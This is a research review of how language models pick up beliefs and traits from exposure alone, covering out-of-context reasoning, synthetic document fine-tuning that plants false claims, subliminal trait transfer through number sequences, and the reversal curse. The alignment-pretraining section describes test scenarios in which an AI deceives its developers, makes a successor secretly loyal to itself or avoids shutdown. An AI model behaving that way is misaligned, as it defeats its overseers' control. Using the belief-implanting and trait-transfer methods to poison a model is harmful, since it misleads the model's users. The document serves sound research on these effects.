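The 17% is an average over seven very different tasks, so scores on individual tasks could vary widely. For example, perfect performance on one chatbot and complete failure on the other six would give an average of 14%. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but larger ones were better at acting on them. Part of that advantage is general skill, because smaller models also did worse when the description was in the prompt.

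In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant". The model had to combine information from separate documents, because it had read in some that a company called Latent had released Pangolin and in others that Pangolin answers in German. The best model averaged 9% across the seven chatbots. With one wording of the prompt, however, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, which is hard to explain unless they had connected the documents.

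Berglund and colleagues built an unexposed control for one further experiment. They trained one copy of LLaMA-7B on all the documents and another on the same documents without the descriptions of Pangolin. They then trained both by reinforcement learning to write film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward

R = sentiment of the review (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German

The prompt was in English and asked only for a review. After 500 steps, the exposed model wrote in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16. The control never learned to earn the bonus, and its average reward levelled off at about 0.94. The two models differed only in whether their training documents included text about Pangolin. Reward made German replies common, but it could only strengthen replies the model had already started to produce.

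### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) used training data that never states what the model has to work out, whereas the Pangolin documents state the rule outright. They trained GPT-3.5 on questions about the distance between "City 50337" and known cities, with answers in kilometres. They then asked the model to name City 50337, which was Paris.

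No single example contains the answer. One gives the distance to Sydney as 16,900 km, which places the city somewhere on a circle about 19,000 km long. The distance to a second city gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points at most, and a third distance is usually enough to tell which point is correct. Some examples gave compass directions, which narrow down the location but don't determine it. The researchers added noise to the distances so that a model could not match them to figures it remembered. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 km away.

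The researchers hid five cities this way (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), with about 5,000 examples of each, and trained ten models with different code numbers. On average the models named the right city 56% of the time, although their training included no questions of that kind. Because a model might answer "Paris" to every question, the researchers compared that rate with how often the models gave the same answer for the wrong code number. A model that had learned which five cities were hidden, but not which code number belonged to which city, would be right 20% of the time.

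The models may not have needed a precise location to identify each hidden city. Their distance estimates for far-off cities were wrong by 283 km on average, but each hidden city is probably the most famous one in its area. The models could also pick the right city from a list of cities in the same country, but fame would help there too.

In another task, where fame can't help, the models learned to predict the flips of a simulated coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence. The models were not very accurate when asked for the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin gave the answer "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. Treutlein and colleagues used this difference to identify which coin a model was trained on, and were correct for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all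 eight GPT-4 models.

With up to 200 training examples in the prompt and no written reasoning allowed, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task than it did after fine-tuning, and it essentially failed to identify the cities. Models usually do better with information in the prompt than with information stored in their weights. The result suggests that the fine-tuned models did not work out the city by recalling their examples at question time, since GPT-3.5 was bad at this even with examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning used far more examples, but increasing the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 hardly helped.

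### Two new facts are harder to combine

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can chain two invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". They trained four models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs. For 450 pairs, the training data also included a question combining the two facts, such as where Russ's spouse was born, and its answer. They tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 pairs.

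The models recalled the separate facts perfectly, and they did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. One possible cause is that a model processes text in a fixed sequence of layers, so it must look up a person's spouse in an earlier layer than the spouse's birthplace. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained the facts about spouses into the early layers of Llama 3 and the facts about birthplaces into later ones, but this didn't help.

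The models did succeed when both facts appeared in the same training document, or when they had learned one of them in pretraining. A model that has just learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python can often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Similarly, the hidden-city models had learned about the city's food in pretraining, and only the link between the code number and the city was new. When they had to choose a typical food of City 50337, they gave the right one a probability of 57%, even though the alternatives were foods from neighbouring countries. GPT-3, likewise, could already answer in German.

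### From observed replies to a name

A model that has read about Pangolin might also infer the name from German replies. Inferring the most likely explanation of an observation is called *abduction*. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested it with three chatbots: Pangolin, which answers in German; Albatross, which gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels.

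The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers that described each chatbot without demonstrating its behaviour. The control models were the same two without this training. In the first experiment, each model received a conversation that already contained replies, presented as its own, in the style of one chatbot. The last message asked the model for its name and how it behaves.

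With no earlier replies, the GPT-4o treatment model called itself Pangolin 49% of the time. After one or more German replies, it called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time and Axolotl, the next most common choice, less than 1% of the time.

The other tests of naming failed. Replies full of words beginning with vowels made GPT-4o less likely to call itself Axolotl than it had been with no replies. Wrong yes-or-no answers did not lead it to call itself Albatross, and GPT-4o mini failed the naming tests for all three chatbots. The treatment models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot, but a model can describe replies it has just seen without having read about any chatbot. Imran and colleagues point out that "Pangolin" can take fewer tokens to write than the other names, but that this wouldn't explain why the models also described Pangolin's behaviour more often.

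The control models never identified themselves as any of the chatbots, but this is weak evidence of inference because they had never read that the chatbots existed. The rise from 49% to 84% within the treatment model is better evidence, but it might reflect a simple association. "German" and "Pangolin" appeared together in hundreds of training examples, so German text could make the model more likely to produce the name. Imran and colleagues suggest, but did not run, a test that asks which chatbot would *not* have written the replies. A model relying only on association should answer incorrectly. It would also be useful to train a control model on the same descriptions with the names swapped. That model should call itself by whichever name it had read alongside German.

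In the second experiment, the researchers trained the models to behave like Axolotl in seven rounds, each using example replies with a higher proportion of words beginning with vowels. After four rounds, half the words in the GPT-4o treatment model's replies began with vowels, a level that the control took all seven rounds to reach. Reading about the behaviour had apparently made it easier to learn. There was no such difference for GPT-4o mini.

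If the model had inferred that it was being trained to act as Axolotl, it should have used the name more often with each round. Its use of the name rose for two rounds, then fell, and by the sixth was lower than before the first round. The model may have been forgetting the descriptions as it trained on other text. The descriptions had also shortened the treatment models' replies, which may have affected the comparison with the control. A program chose the example replies by their score, but another model had written them, so the models in the experiment received no reward.

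### A constant direction in the activations

As a language model processes a token, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, to the next. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied how fine-tuning changes these numbers in Gemma 3 12B, an open model. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of extra weights, an adapter, in a single layer. Their tasks included the hidden cities task and one about risk. In the risk task, the model learned to choose cautious options that were not labelled as cautious in the data, and was then asked about its attitude to risk.

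An adapter can add something different at every token. Wang and colleagues compared what it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of an enemy fleet. Almost all the additions lay along the same line, so the effect of fine-tuning was close to

h′ = h + c · v

where h is the original activation, v is a fixed direction and c is a number that can change from token to token. The researchers then dropped the adapter and trained v alone, which worked as well or better on the cautious-choice, city and function tasks. For the hidden cities, they added v only at the tokens of the code name.

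They suggest that the base model already represents concepts such as caution or Tokyo, and that many of its abilities draw on these representations. Training finds a direction that activates the right representation, so the model can use its information about Tokyo when it processes the code name. In the cautious-choice task, the words closest to the learned direction included "cautious" and "lowering".

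This would explain why the learning carries over to so many new questions, but a direction that stands for Tokyo still has to come from somewhere. Before training, nothing connects the code name with Tokyo. Training looks for the v that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(dᵢ | known city i, code name with v added)

where dᵢ is the distance in example i. Many directions would fit the distance to Sydney alone, since it is consistent with a whole circle of places, but few fit thousands of distances at once. The evidence is therefore combined during training, and v stores the result. Evans takes a similar view of such cases, saying that some of the reasoning may happen over the course of training as the model finds a way to compress the data.

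The constant direction describes how the model implements the conclusion and partly explains why the model can use that conclusion so widely. It is evidence against the idea that the model pieces together remembered documents when it answers, and evidence that much of the result comes from pretraining. The model learned a link between a code name and a city, then answered later questions using what it already knew about that city. In the cautious-choice task, it may have learned little more than a tendency to use a concept it already had.

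Some findings fit this account less well. If training activates an existing representation of a concept, we might expect separate training runs to produce similar directions, and those directions to resemble the difference between the model's activations for the real name and for the code name. Wang and colleagues checked both for the function task and found low similarity. Different directions could have the same effect in later layers, but this has not been shown. Treutlein and colleagues' models also learned functions such as x + 883. The models are unlikely to have had a ready-made concept for this function, although they had concepts of addition and the number 883.

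The evidence also comes from a restricted kind of training. When Wang and colleagues put adapters in every layer, Gemma almost completely failed the out-of-context tests for cities and functions, so the account may not describe how GPT-3.5 passed them. They did not test Pangolin, whose behaviour depends on the name in the prompt. But adding a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour. In another task, a vector always added at the same position made the model take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model could not report that it had such a trigger, but neither could a model trained with an adapter, so this failure doesn't show a limit specific to constant vectors.

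### Low success rates and model size

Even a low score can be good evidence that an ability exists. GPT-3's 17% is well above the 2% it scored without training, and a model is very unlikely to answer an English question in German by accident. But these scores don't show that models routinely draw the conclusions their training data implies. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable and found that it varied with the wording of the prompt.

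Larger models usually did better. Berglund and colleagues found this within both the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families, and GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On three of the four, GPT-4 was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage did not come only from fitting the data more closely. But OpenAI has not published how the two models or their fine-tuning differ, so size may not be the cause. Size also didn't help in Balesni and colleagues' test, where GPT-4o combined two new facts no better than an 8-billion-parameter model.

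All of these experiments used models from early 2025 or earlier, so the rates may understate what current models can do. Ryan Greenblatt later tested multi-step reasoning without written steps, and Evans calls those tests a notable update on the earlier work. They used facts from pretraining, so memorized answers are harder to rule out.

### Is this supervised learning?

In the hidden-city experiment, every training example was a question followed by its correct answer, and the prediction loss applied only to the answer. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so one could reasonably object that a model trained on thousands of correct answers has not learned from mere exposure.

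The answers taught the model to give distances, though, and no example named a hidden city, so supervision can't have supplied the name directly. There was also no reward, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's question practice. The objection is stronger against extending the result to pretraining, where a few relevant distances would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences and the model would have no run of 5,000 questions about one place to direct its learning. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that their specially made datasets may have made the task easier, although they think the variety of pretraining data could also help.

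Feedback may have influenced the experiments through the choice of method. Treutlein and colleagues wrote most of their training data as Python code because this had worked better in preliminary experiments. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had also received earlier training with reward, which may have improved their ability to answer questions about what they had learned.

The Pangolin experiment largely avoids these problems. GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 were base models, the training documents were plain descriptions, and GPT-3 reached 17% with no examples of a chatbot following its description.

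## Experiments on beliefs and traits acquired from training data

The documents about Pangolin described an invented chatbot, so they did not contradict anything GPT-3 had already learned. Other researchers have trained models on text that conflicts with what the models had already learned, or on text that might change how the models behave. Their results are evidence about whether exposure alone can give a model something like a belief or a character trait.

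### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* is further training on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description may have to explain whether a year on Earth is still the same length.
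2. Have a language model list types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, think of ideas for each type, write the documents, and then criticize and revise them. This produces about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each.
3. Put a short tag at the start of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these two measures, the model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.
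4. Train an adapter on the mixture with the usual prediction loss, leaving the tag out of the loss.

Nobody scores the model's answers during this training. However, the chat model had presumably received feedback earlier, and Slocum and colleagues used test results to choose the best of several versions of the procedure.

### Which claims took hold

Slocum and colleagues compared this training with two other ways of implanting a claim. One was a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), which they chose from 20 that Claude wrote to be as convincing as possible. The other was a model-editing method that directly rewrites the stored link between a subject and a fact.

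The researchers tested whether a model used a claim by giving it tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. A model trained to believe that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The researchers also tested whether the model still accepted the claim when challenged. They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. A judge model decided whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

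The system prompt and the synthetic documents both led models to use the claims in related tasks, but the prompted models often gave them up under challenge. Model editing did badly throughout. Models trained on the documents usually held on to the claims, depending on how plausible they were:

| Type of claim | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Survived challenge; looked like a true belief inside the model |
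| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Survived challenge; three of five looked like true beliefs |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly survived challenge; differed from true beliefs |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge; differed from true beliefs |

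The first row is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. The researchers picked surprising real events and claimed they did not happen, so the original model often treated the false version as plausible even before this training. The original model also declined to answer about half of the open questions on these events, while the trained model declined a fifth. The scores cover only the questions each model answered. The other rows are more informative because the models had already seen text that contradicted the claims.

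Some models accepted a claim in one setting but not in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In a test of six claims with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently weaken the false beliefs, and the model rarely reversed a conclusion once it had reached one.

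Slocum and colleagues looked for belief inside a model using *probes*, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations. A standard probe trained on general knowledge classified most of the implanted claims as true. But it also classified most claims given only in a system prompt as true, and the models abandoned those claims fairly easily, so passing this test is poor evidence of a firm belief.

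In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes could now identify most of the false claims, including all of the subtle and obvious ones. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of that wording.

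### Consistency and credibility

Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of the documents mattered. They started with deliberately poor documents that contradicted the described world in places, supported the claim only vaguely, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude improve one feature at a time. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly made models believe it much more often, while making the documents look realistic helped far less.

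They next changed who was speaking in good documents. It made no difference whether the people and institutions were real and respected, invented, or missing. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

Prediction loss may explain why consistency mattered more than the credibility of the source. If every document assumes the same false fact, learning that fact helps predict all of them, while a document that contradicts it pushes the weights the other way. The loss has no term for a source's credibility. A model could still learn to discount unreliable sources if that helped it predict text, and Slocum and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Krasheninnikov and colleagues that suggests models do something like this. In Slocum and colleagues' own test, each set of documents had one kind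 of source, and every document supported the claim. The test never set a respected source against a doubtful one, so it doesn't show that credibility is irrelevant when sources conflict.

The variety of the documents also mattered, as it had for Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, using more prompts to generate them barely changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved results on the tests of wider use. Models typically adopted a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible claims needed more. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted the training's success fairly well (r² near 0.6).

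A model could pick up a false belief the same way from an error that many web pages repeat, without any developer intending it. However, half of the documents in these experiments supported a single claim. In ordinary pretraining, the share supporting any one claim would be tiny, and other documents would probably contradict it.

### Facts placed in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed between special tags in its system prompt. They generated about 10,000 false claims and several hundred documents for each. Each of the main training examples had a claim between the tags, followed by a document that assumed it was true, and the loss covered only the document. They also included some true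 claims, as well as ordinary instructions paired with the original model's answers. These instructions had no relevant claim in the prompt and taught the model to behave as before when it had no claim to use. They then tested Qwen3-8B on claims that had not appeared in its training.

An answer counted towards the *belief rate* only if it followed the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after 10,000. Much of this rise came from a change in how the model presented the claims, since the original model's answers also followed many of them but nearly always mentioned their source.

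The trained model's belief was shallower than the belief produced by training on documents about one particular claim. The model abandoned its answer more often when a user questioned it, and it did worse on questions that took the truth for granted. It did particularly badly on questions about events after its training data ended. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model had no other information about those events, so it attributed the claims to the prompt. Slocum and colleagues had found claims about such events the easiest to implant through the weights.

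The researchers also translated the model's activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the original model read a false claim, but rare after training. This suggests that the trained model was not internally rejecting the claim, although a word count could miss a rejection in another form.

Sutradhar and Roger then added a GRPO stage that rewarded answers that followed the claim without citing the prompt. This raised the belief rate on several tests, in some cases to about the level reached by training on the claim itself. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of success, which they acknowledge makes the measure harder to trust. The version without reward is better evidence about exposure. In that version, the model learned from documents to treat whatever appeared between the tags as established knowledge, but it didn't learn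 the test claims themselves in training.

### Pretraining on texts about AI

Training documents can also describe how AI systems behave, and a model trained on them may behave as they describe when it later answers as an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* using models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

The researchers used Claude to write 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One action was *aligned*, meaning in keeping with the aims of the model's developers, and the other was *misaligned*, such as deceiving the developers, gaining power or avoiding shutdown. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the official specification or be secretly loyal to the AI's own values.

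For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and as many in which it takes the misaligned one. They added the aligned documents to one model's training data and the misaligned documents to another's, at about 1% of the total. They generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks. For a third model, they removed about 9% of the pretraining data, consisting of most text about AI and some about non-human villains. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

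| Training data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Texts about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Texts about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The clear result is the fall from 45% to 9%. Guessing would give 50%, so the 45% for ordinary text doesn't show a strong inclination to misbehave. Adding generated documents about AI can't by itself explain the fall, because documents showing bad behaviour, made by the same process, raised the score slightly. The score fell as far on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't just memorized what to do in each situation. However, Claude wrote both sets of questions, so the aligned answers may share a style that the model learned to prefer.

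The model trained without most text about AI is the best evidence here of learning that nobody intended. People who write novels and news stories about dangerous machines are not trying to train one, yet the model trained on such text chose the misaligned action 14 to 18 percentage points more often than the model trained without most of it. However, the filter removed a lot of text, some of which may have affected the score for other reasons. Adding more examples of bad behaviour also left the textbook score at 40%, which suggests that such examples do not teach bad behaviour in general.

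All four models then trained on the same 2.15 million example conversations, followed by the same 270,000 pairs of responses in which one was marked as better. When told in a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had been trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Much of the difference therefore remained after training that included feedback.

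The effect of the documents about badly behaved AI did not last through the later training, after which the model trained on them scored better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour may make a model easier to train away from it. They also report that adding documents only in the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit, and that the added texts lowered average scores on seven benchmarks by at most 4 points.

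### Role-play and question format

These models may only have been playing a role, which is close to what Tice and colleagues set out to measure. They define an *alignment prior* as the range of behaviour that a base model shows when told to act as a particular character, such as an AI assistant. The scores therefore show that the texts changed what the model predicts an assistant will do, not that it has aims of its own. This distinction matters less for a chatbot, which plays the assistant in nearly every conversation. However, the test asked models to choose between two written actions, which is very different from taking an action.

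Familiarity with the question format is unlikely to explain the differences, because all the models trained on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. The researchers also asked each test question in eight versions, with the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50%.

The 51% result is harder to explain. For each article question, that model had been trained on thousands of documents in which an AI took the misaligned action. If it had learned only to predict what AIs do in such situations, it should have chosen that action much more than half the time. The two kinds of document evidently did not have equal and opposite effects. The evidence here is much weaker for the harmful effect, which Tice and colleagues call "self-fulfilling misalignment", than for the beneficial one.

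To test implanted beliefs, Slocum and colleagues compared their trained model with one told to pretend a claim was true. The pretending model did well on plain questions but poorly when also told to scrutinize its reasoning. The trained model mostly kept to the claim even when told to answer according to what it actually believed, so it was not pretending in the way an instructed model does. These tests could not, however, distinguish a model with a real belief from one that had learned to pretend under every kind of questioning. Sutradhar and Roger avoid this issue by using "believes" to mean only that a model behaves as if it believes something.

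### Traits carried by numbers

In all of these experiments, the training text was about the claim or behaviour that the researchers tested. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can also acquire a trait from data that appears unrelated to it, which they called *subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the basic experiment. A chat model, the teacher, gets a system prompt telling it that it loves cats. It then continues thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers, and a program discards every reply that contains anything else. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this filtering removed 23–38% of the data in Cloud and colleagues' version. The student, which starts as the same model without the system prompt, trains on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal,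 it answers "cat" more often than it did before training.

The student model learns from exposure, because it trains with ordinary prediction loss on text that another model wrote. Cloud and colleagues found strong effects in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found an effect for only a few animals.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a mathematical result that helps explain how this could happen. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and training on some trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. The student then takes one step towards matching the teacher's outputs on some unrelated inputs. Let J be the matrix that gives the rate at which each of those outputs changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about J·d, so with a squared-error loss and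 a step size η,

student's step = η · Jᵀ · J · d

d · (student's step) = η · ‖J · d‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher moved in the direction that most improved its score on the trait, the student's score will improve or stay the same.

A model with two weights, both starting at zero, illustrates this. Its visible output is w₁ + w₂ and its trait is w₁. The teacher raises w₁ by 0.1, which raises the visible output by 0.1. The student is trained only on that output. It can match the teacher's output by raising both weights by 0.05, which also raises its trait by 0.05. If the student is instead a different model whose visible output is w₂ − w₁, gradient descent lowers w₁ to raise that output, so the student's trait falls even though the teacher's rose.

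The result assumes a shared starting point, a small change in the teacher, and a single small step by a student that matches the teacher's outputs. It also guarantees progress on the trait only if the teacher's change affects those outputs. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's change. The number experiments depart further from these assumptions, because the teacher usually has a special prompt instead of changed weights, and the student takes hundreds of steps on sampled numbers.

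Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied subliminal learning over many training steps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognized 55% of real digits, averaged over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

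The student moved very slightly towards better digit recognition in 78% of its steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that improved digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. In this network, at least, the small alignment between the two goals caused the learning.

Cloud and colleagues' language models generally failed to pass on traits when the teacher and student came from different base models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that resembles Wang and colleagues' account of out-of-context reasoning. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and that training the student on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. Undoing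 the student's shift removed more than half of the trait. The shift can also have arbitrary effects on which numbers a model writes, and these effects differ between models. A student with a different base model can therefore learn to predict the numbers without acquiring the preference.

This account also predicts which traits students will acquire. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the direction to the original model did not make it prefer the animal, and students did not acquire those preferences either.

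### Is the effect an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Most of the experiments on open models trained only an adapter, using a cheap method called *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). For each matrix of original weights W₀, the model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

where α sets the size of the change and A and B are two narrow matrices whose shared dimension, r, is called the rank. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 has only 64,000.

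Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students at different ranks and found that the effect rose and then fell:

| Share of answers naming the animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 10.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 21.4% | 13.5% | 2.1% |

The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and Nief and colleagues conclude that it is an artefact of low-rank adapters. They suggest that a student could memorize how often each number appears, but that a restricted adapter sometimes finds a solution that links those frequencies to the preference. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training.

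The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. Students trained with rank-32 adapters and Qwen's default system prompt, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, named wolves in 50% of answers under that prompt but in only 13% with no system prompt. When Nief and colleagues applied the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect remained for cats and eagles. A developer who tested the student under a different prompt could easily miss the trait.

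Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, provide evidence against the general claim. They trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small base model, and the preference still passed from teacher to student. They used plain gradient descent and needed a much higher learning rate than usual. Blank and colleagues had found plain gradient descent unable to transmit traits, although Nief and colleagues had already got it to work. These results suggest that a failure at one setting is weak evidence that an effect is impossible.

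The two findings are compatible. Low-rank adapters are not necessary in every model, but none of these studies has shown the effect with full fine-tuning in a chat model as large as Qwen2.5-7B. The implications of the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 results are also unclear, since OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Tang and colleagues also found that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. They trained many students with varied settings and compared each with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and how large the gain was in those cases.

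| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points | 44.8 points |
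| Pythia and OLMo models | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

Far more students beat every control than expected by chance, so preferences sometimes pass between different models. But the typical gain is small, and the medians exclude students that did not beat every control. These results fit a weaker version of the theory, in which a shared starting point makes transfer much more likely and much stronger.

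The signal in the numbers may be quite simple. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in an unbiased model's sequences with one drawn at random, matching how often the biased teacher began its replies with each number. This destroyed any pattern in the order of the numbers, but the Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the preference that the original sequences had produced. For OLMo models, the range was 5–36%. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers largely removed the effect in a chat model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains the shuffling result by treating the teacher as a random network, in which small changes to the output scramble the hidden signal, but this explanation doesn't fit the Pythia results.

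In other experiments, Tang and colleagues had the student write the text and trained it towards the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The student acquired the teacher's preferences more consistently and with less training. But using the teacher's probabilities to correct the student's own output is a kind of feedback, so only the experiments that trained the student on numbers the teacher generated are evidence about exposure.

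### Transfer between related traits

A student may also acquire a preference that the teacher never had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on a teacher with trait z changed the student's preference for every trait z′ in the same category:

gain(z, z′) = average over questions of log [ p(z′ after training) / p(z′ before training) ]

The experiments compared 30 traits at a time, such as 30 colours or 30 animals, in students that started from the same model as their teachers. A teacher told to love emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's trait came first in the other 24.7%, compared with the 3.3% expected by chance, so the teachers' numbers did carry information about the particular trait.

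A logarithmic gain can exaggerate changes in rare answers, since going from 0.1% to 0.4% counts as much as going from 10% to 40%. But Zhao and Zhong report that the pattern persists when they rank the answers by their final probabilities. Gains were also larger among related traits, such as colours of similar hue, in all 30 combinations of model, category and data type they tested.

This makes unintended learning harder to find. A developer can remove every mention of a trait from the training data and still pass the trait on, because the signal doesn't depend on what the text means. A developer who tests the student model only for the teacher model's exact trait may also see little change, even though the student's preference for something similar has grown.

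## Tests of information that training did not require

In experiments on subliminal learning, models acquired preferences that their training text never mentioned. By contrast, a model may train on a plain statement of a fact and repeat it correctly, yet be unable to answer a slightly different question about it. These failures are the strongest evidence that language models learn mostly what their training task requires.

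### The reversal curse

Some of the researchers who tested the Pangolin chatbot also reported the best-known failure of this kind. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each. Some facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always put the description first. A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to teach the model that such facts can be reversed. The largest model scored as follows on the first two groups:

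| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A score of zero could hide partial learning, so the researchers also looked at probabilities. When the models were given a description, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training set. Changing the model size or training settings did not help, nor did using a larger dataset. But models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

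*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces the failure to the training objective. If each word is one token, the total prediction loss on "Plato taught Aristotle" is

−log p(Plato) − log p(taught | Plato) − log p(Aristotle | Plato taught)

This sentence does not directly train the model to predict Plato from Aristotle, because no term in the training objective contains that probability. A model could still learn the reverse prediction indirectly. People often write the same fact in both orders, so a model that had learned this pattern would raise the probability of the second order after training on the first. Berglund and colleagues found no sign of such an increase.

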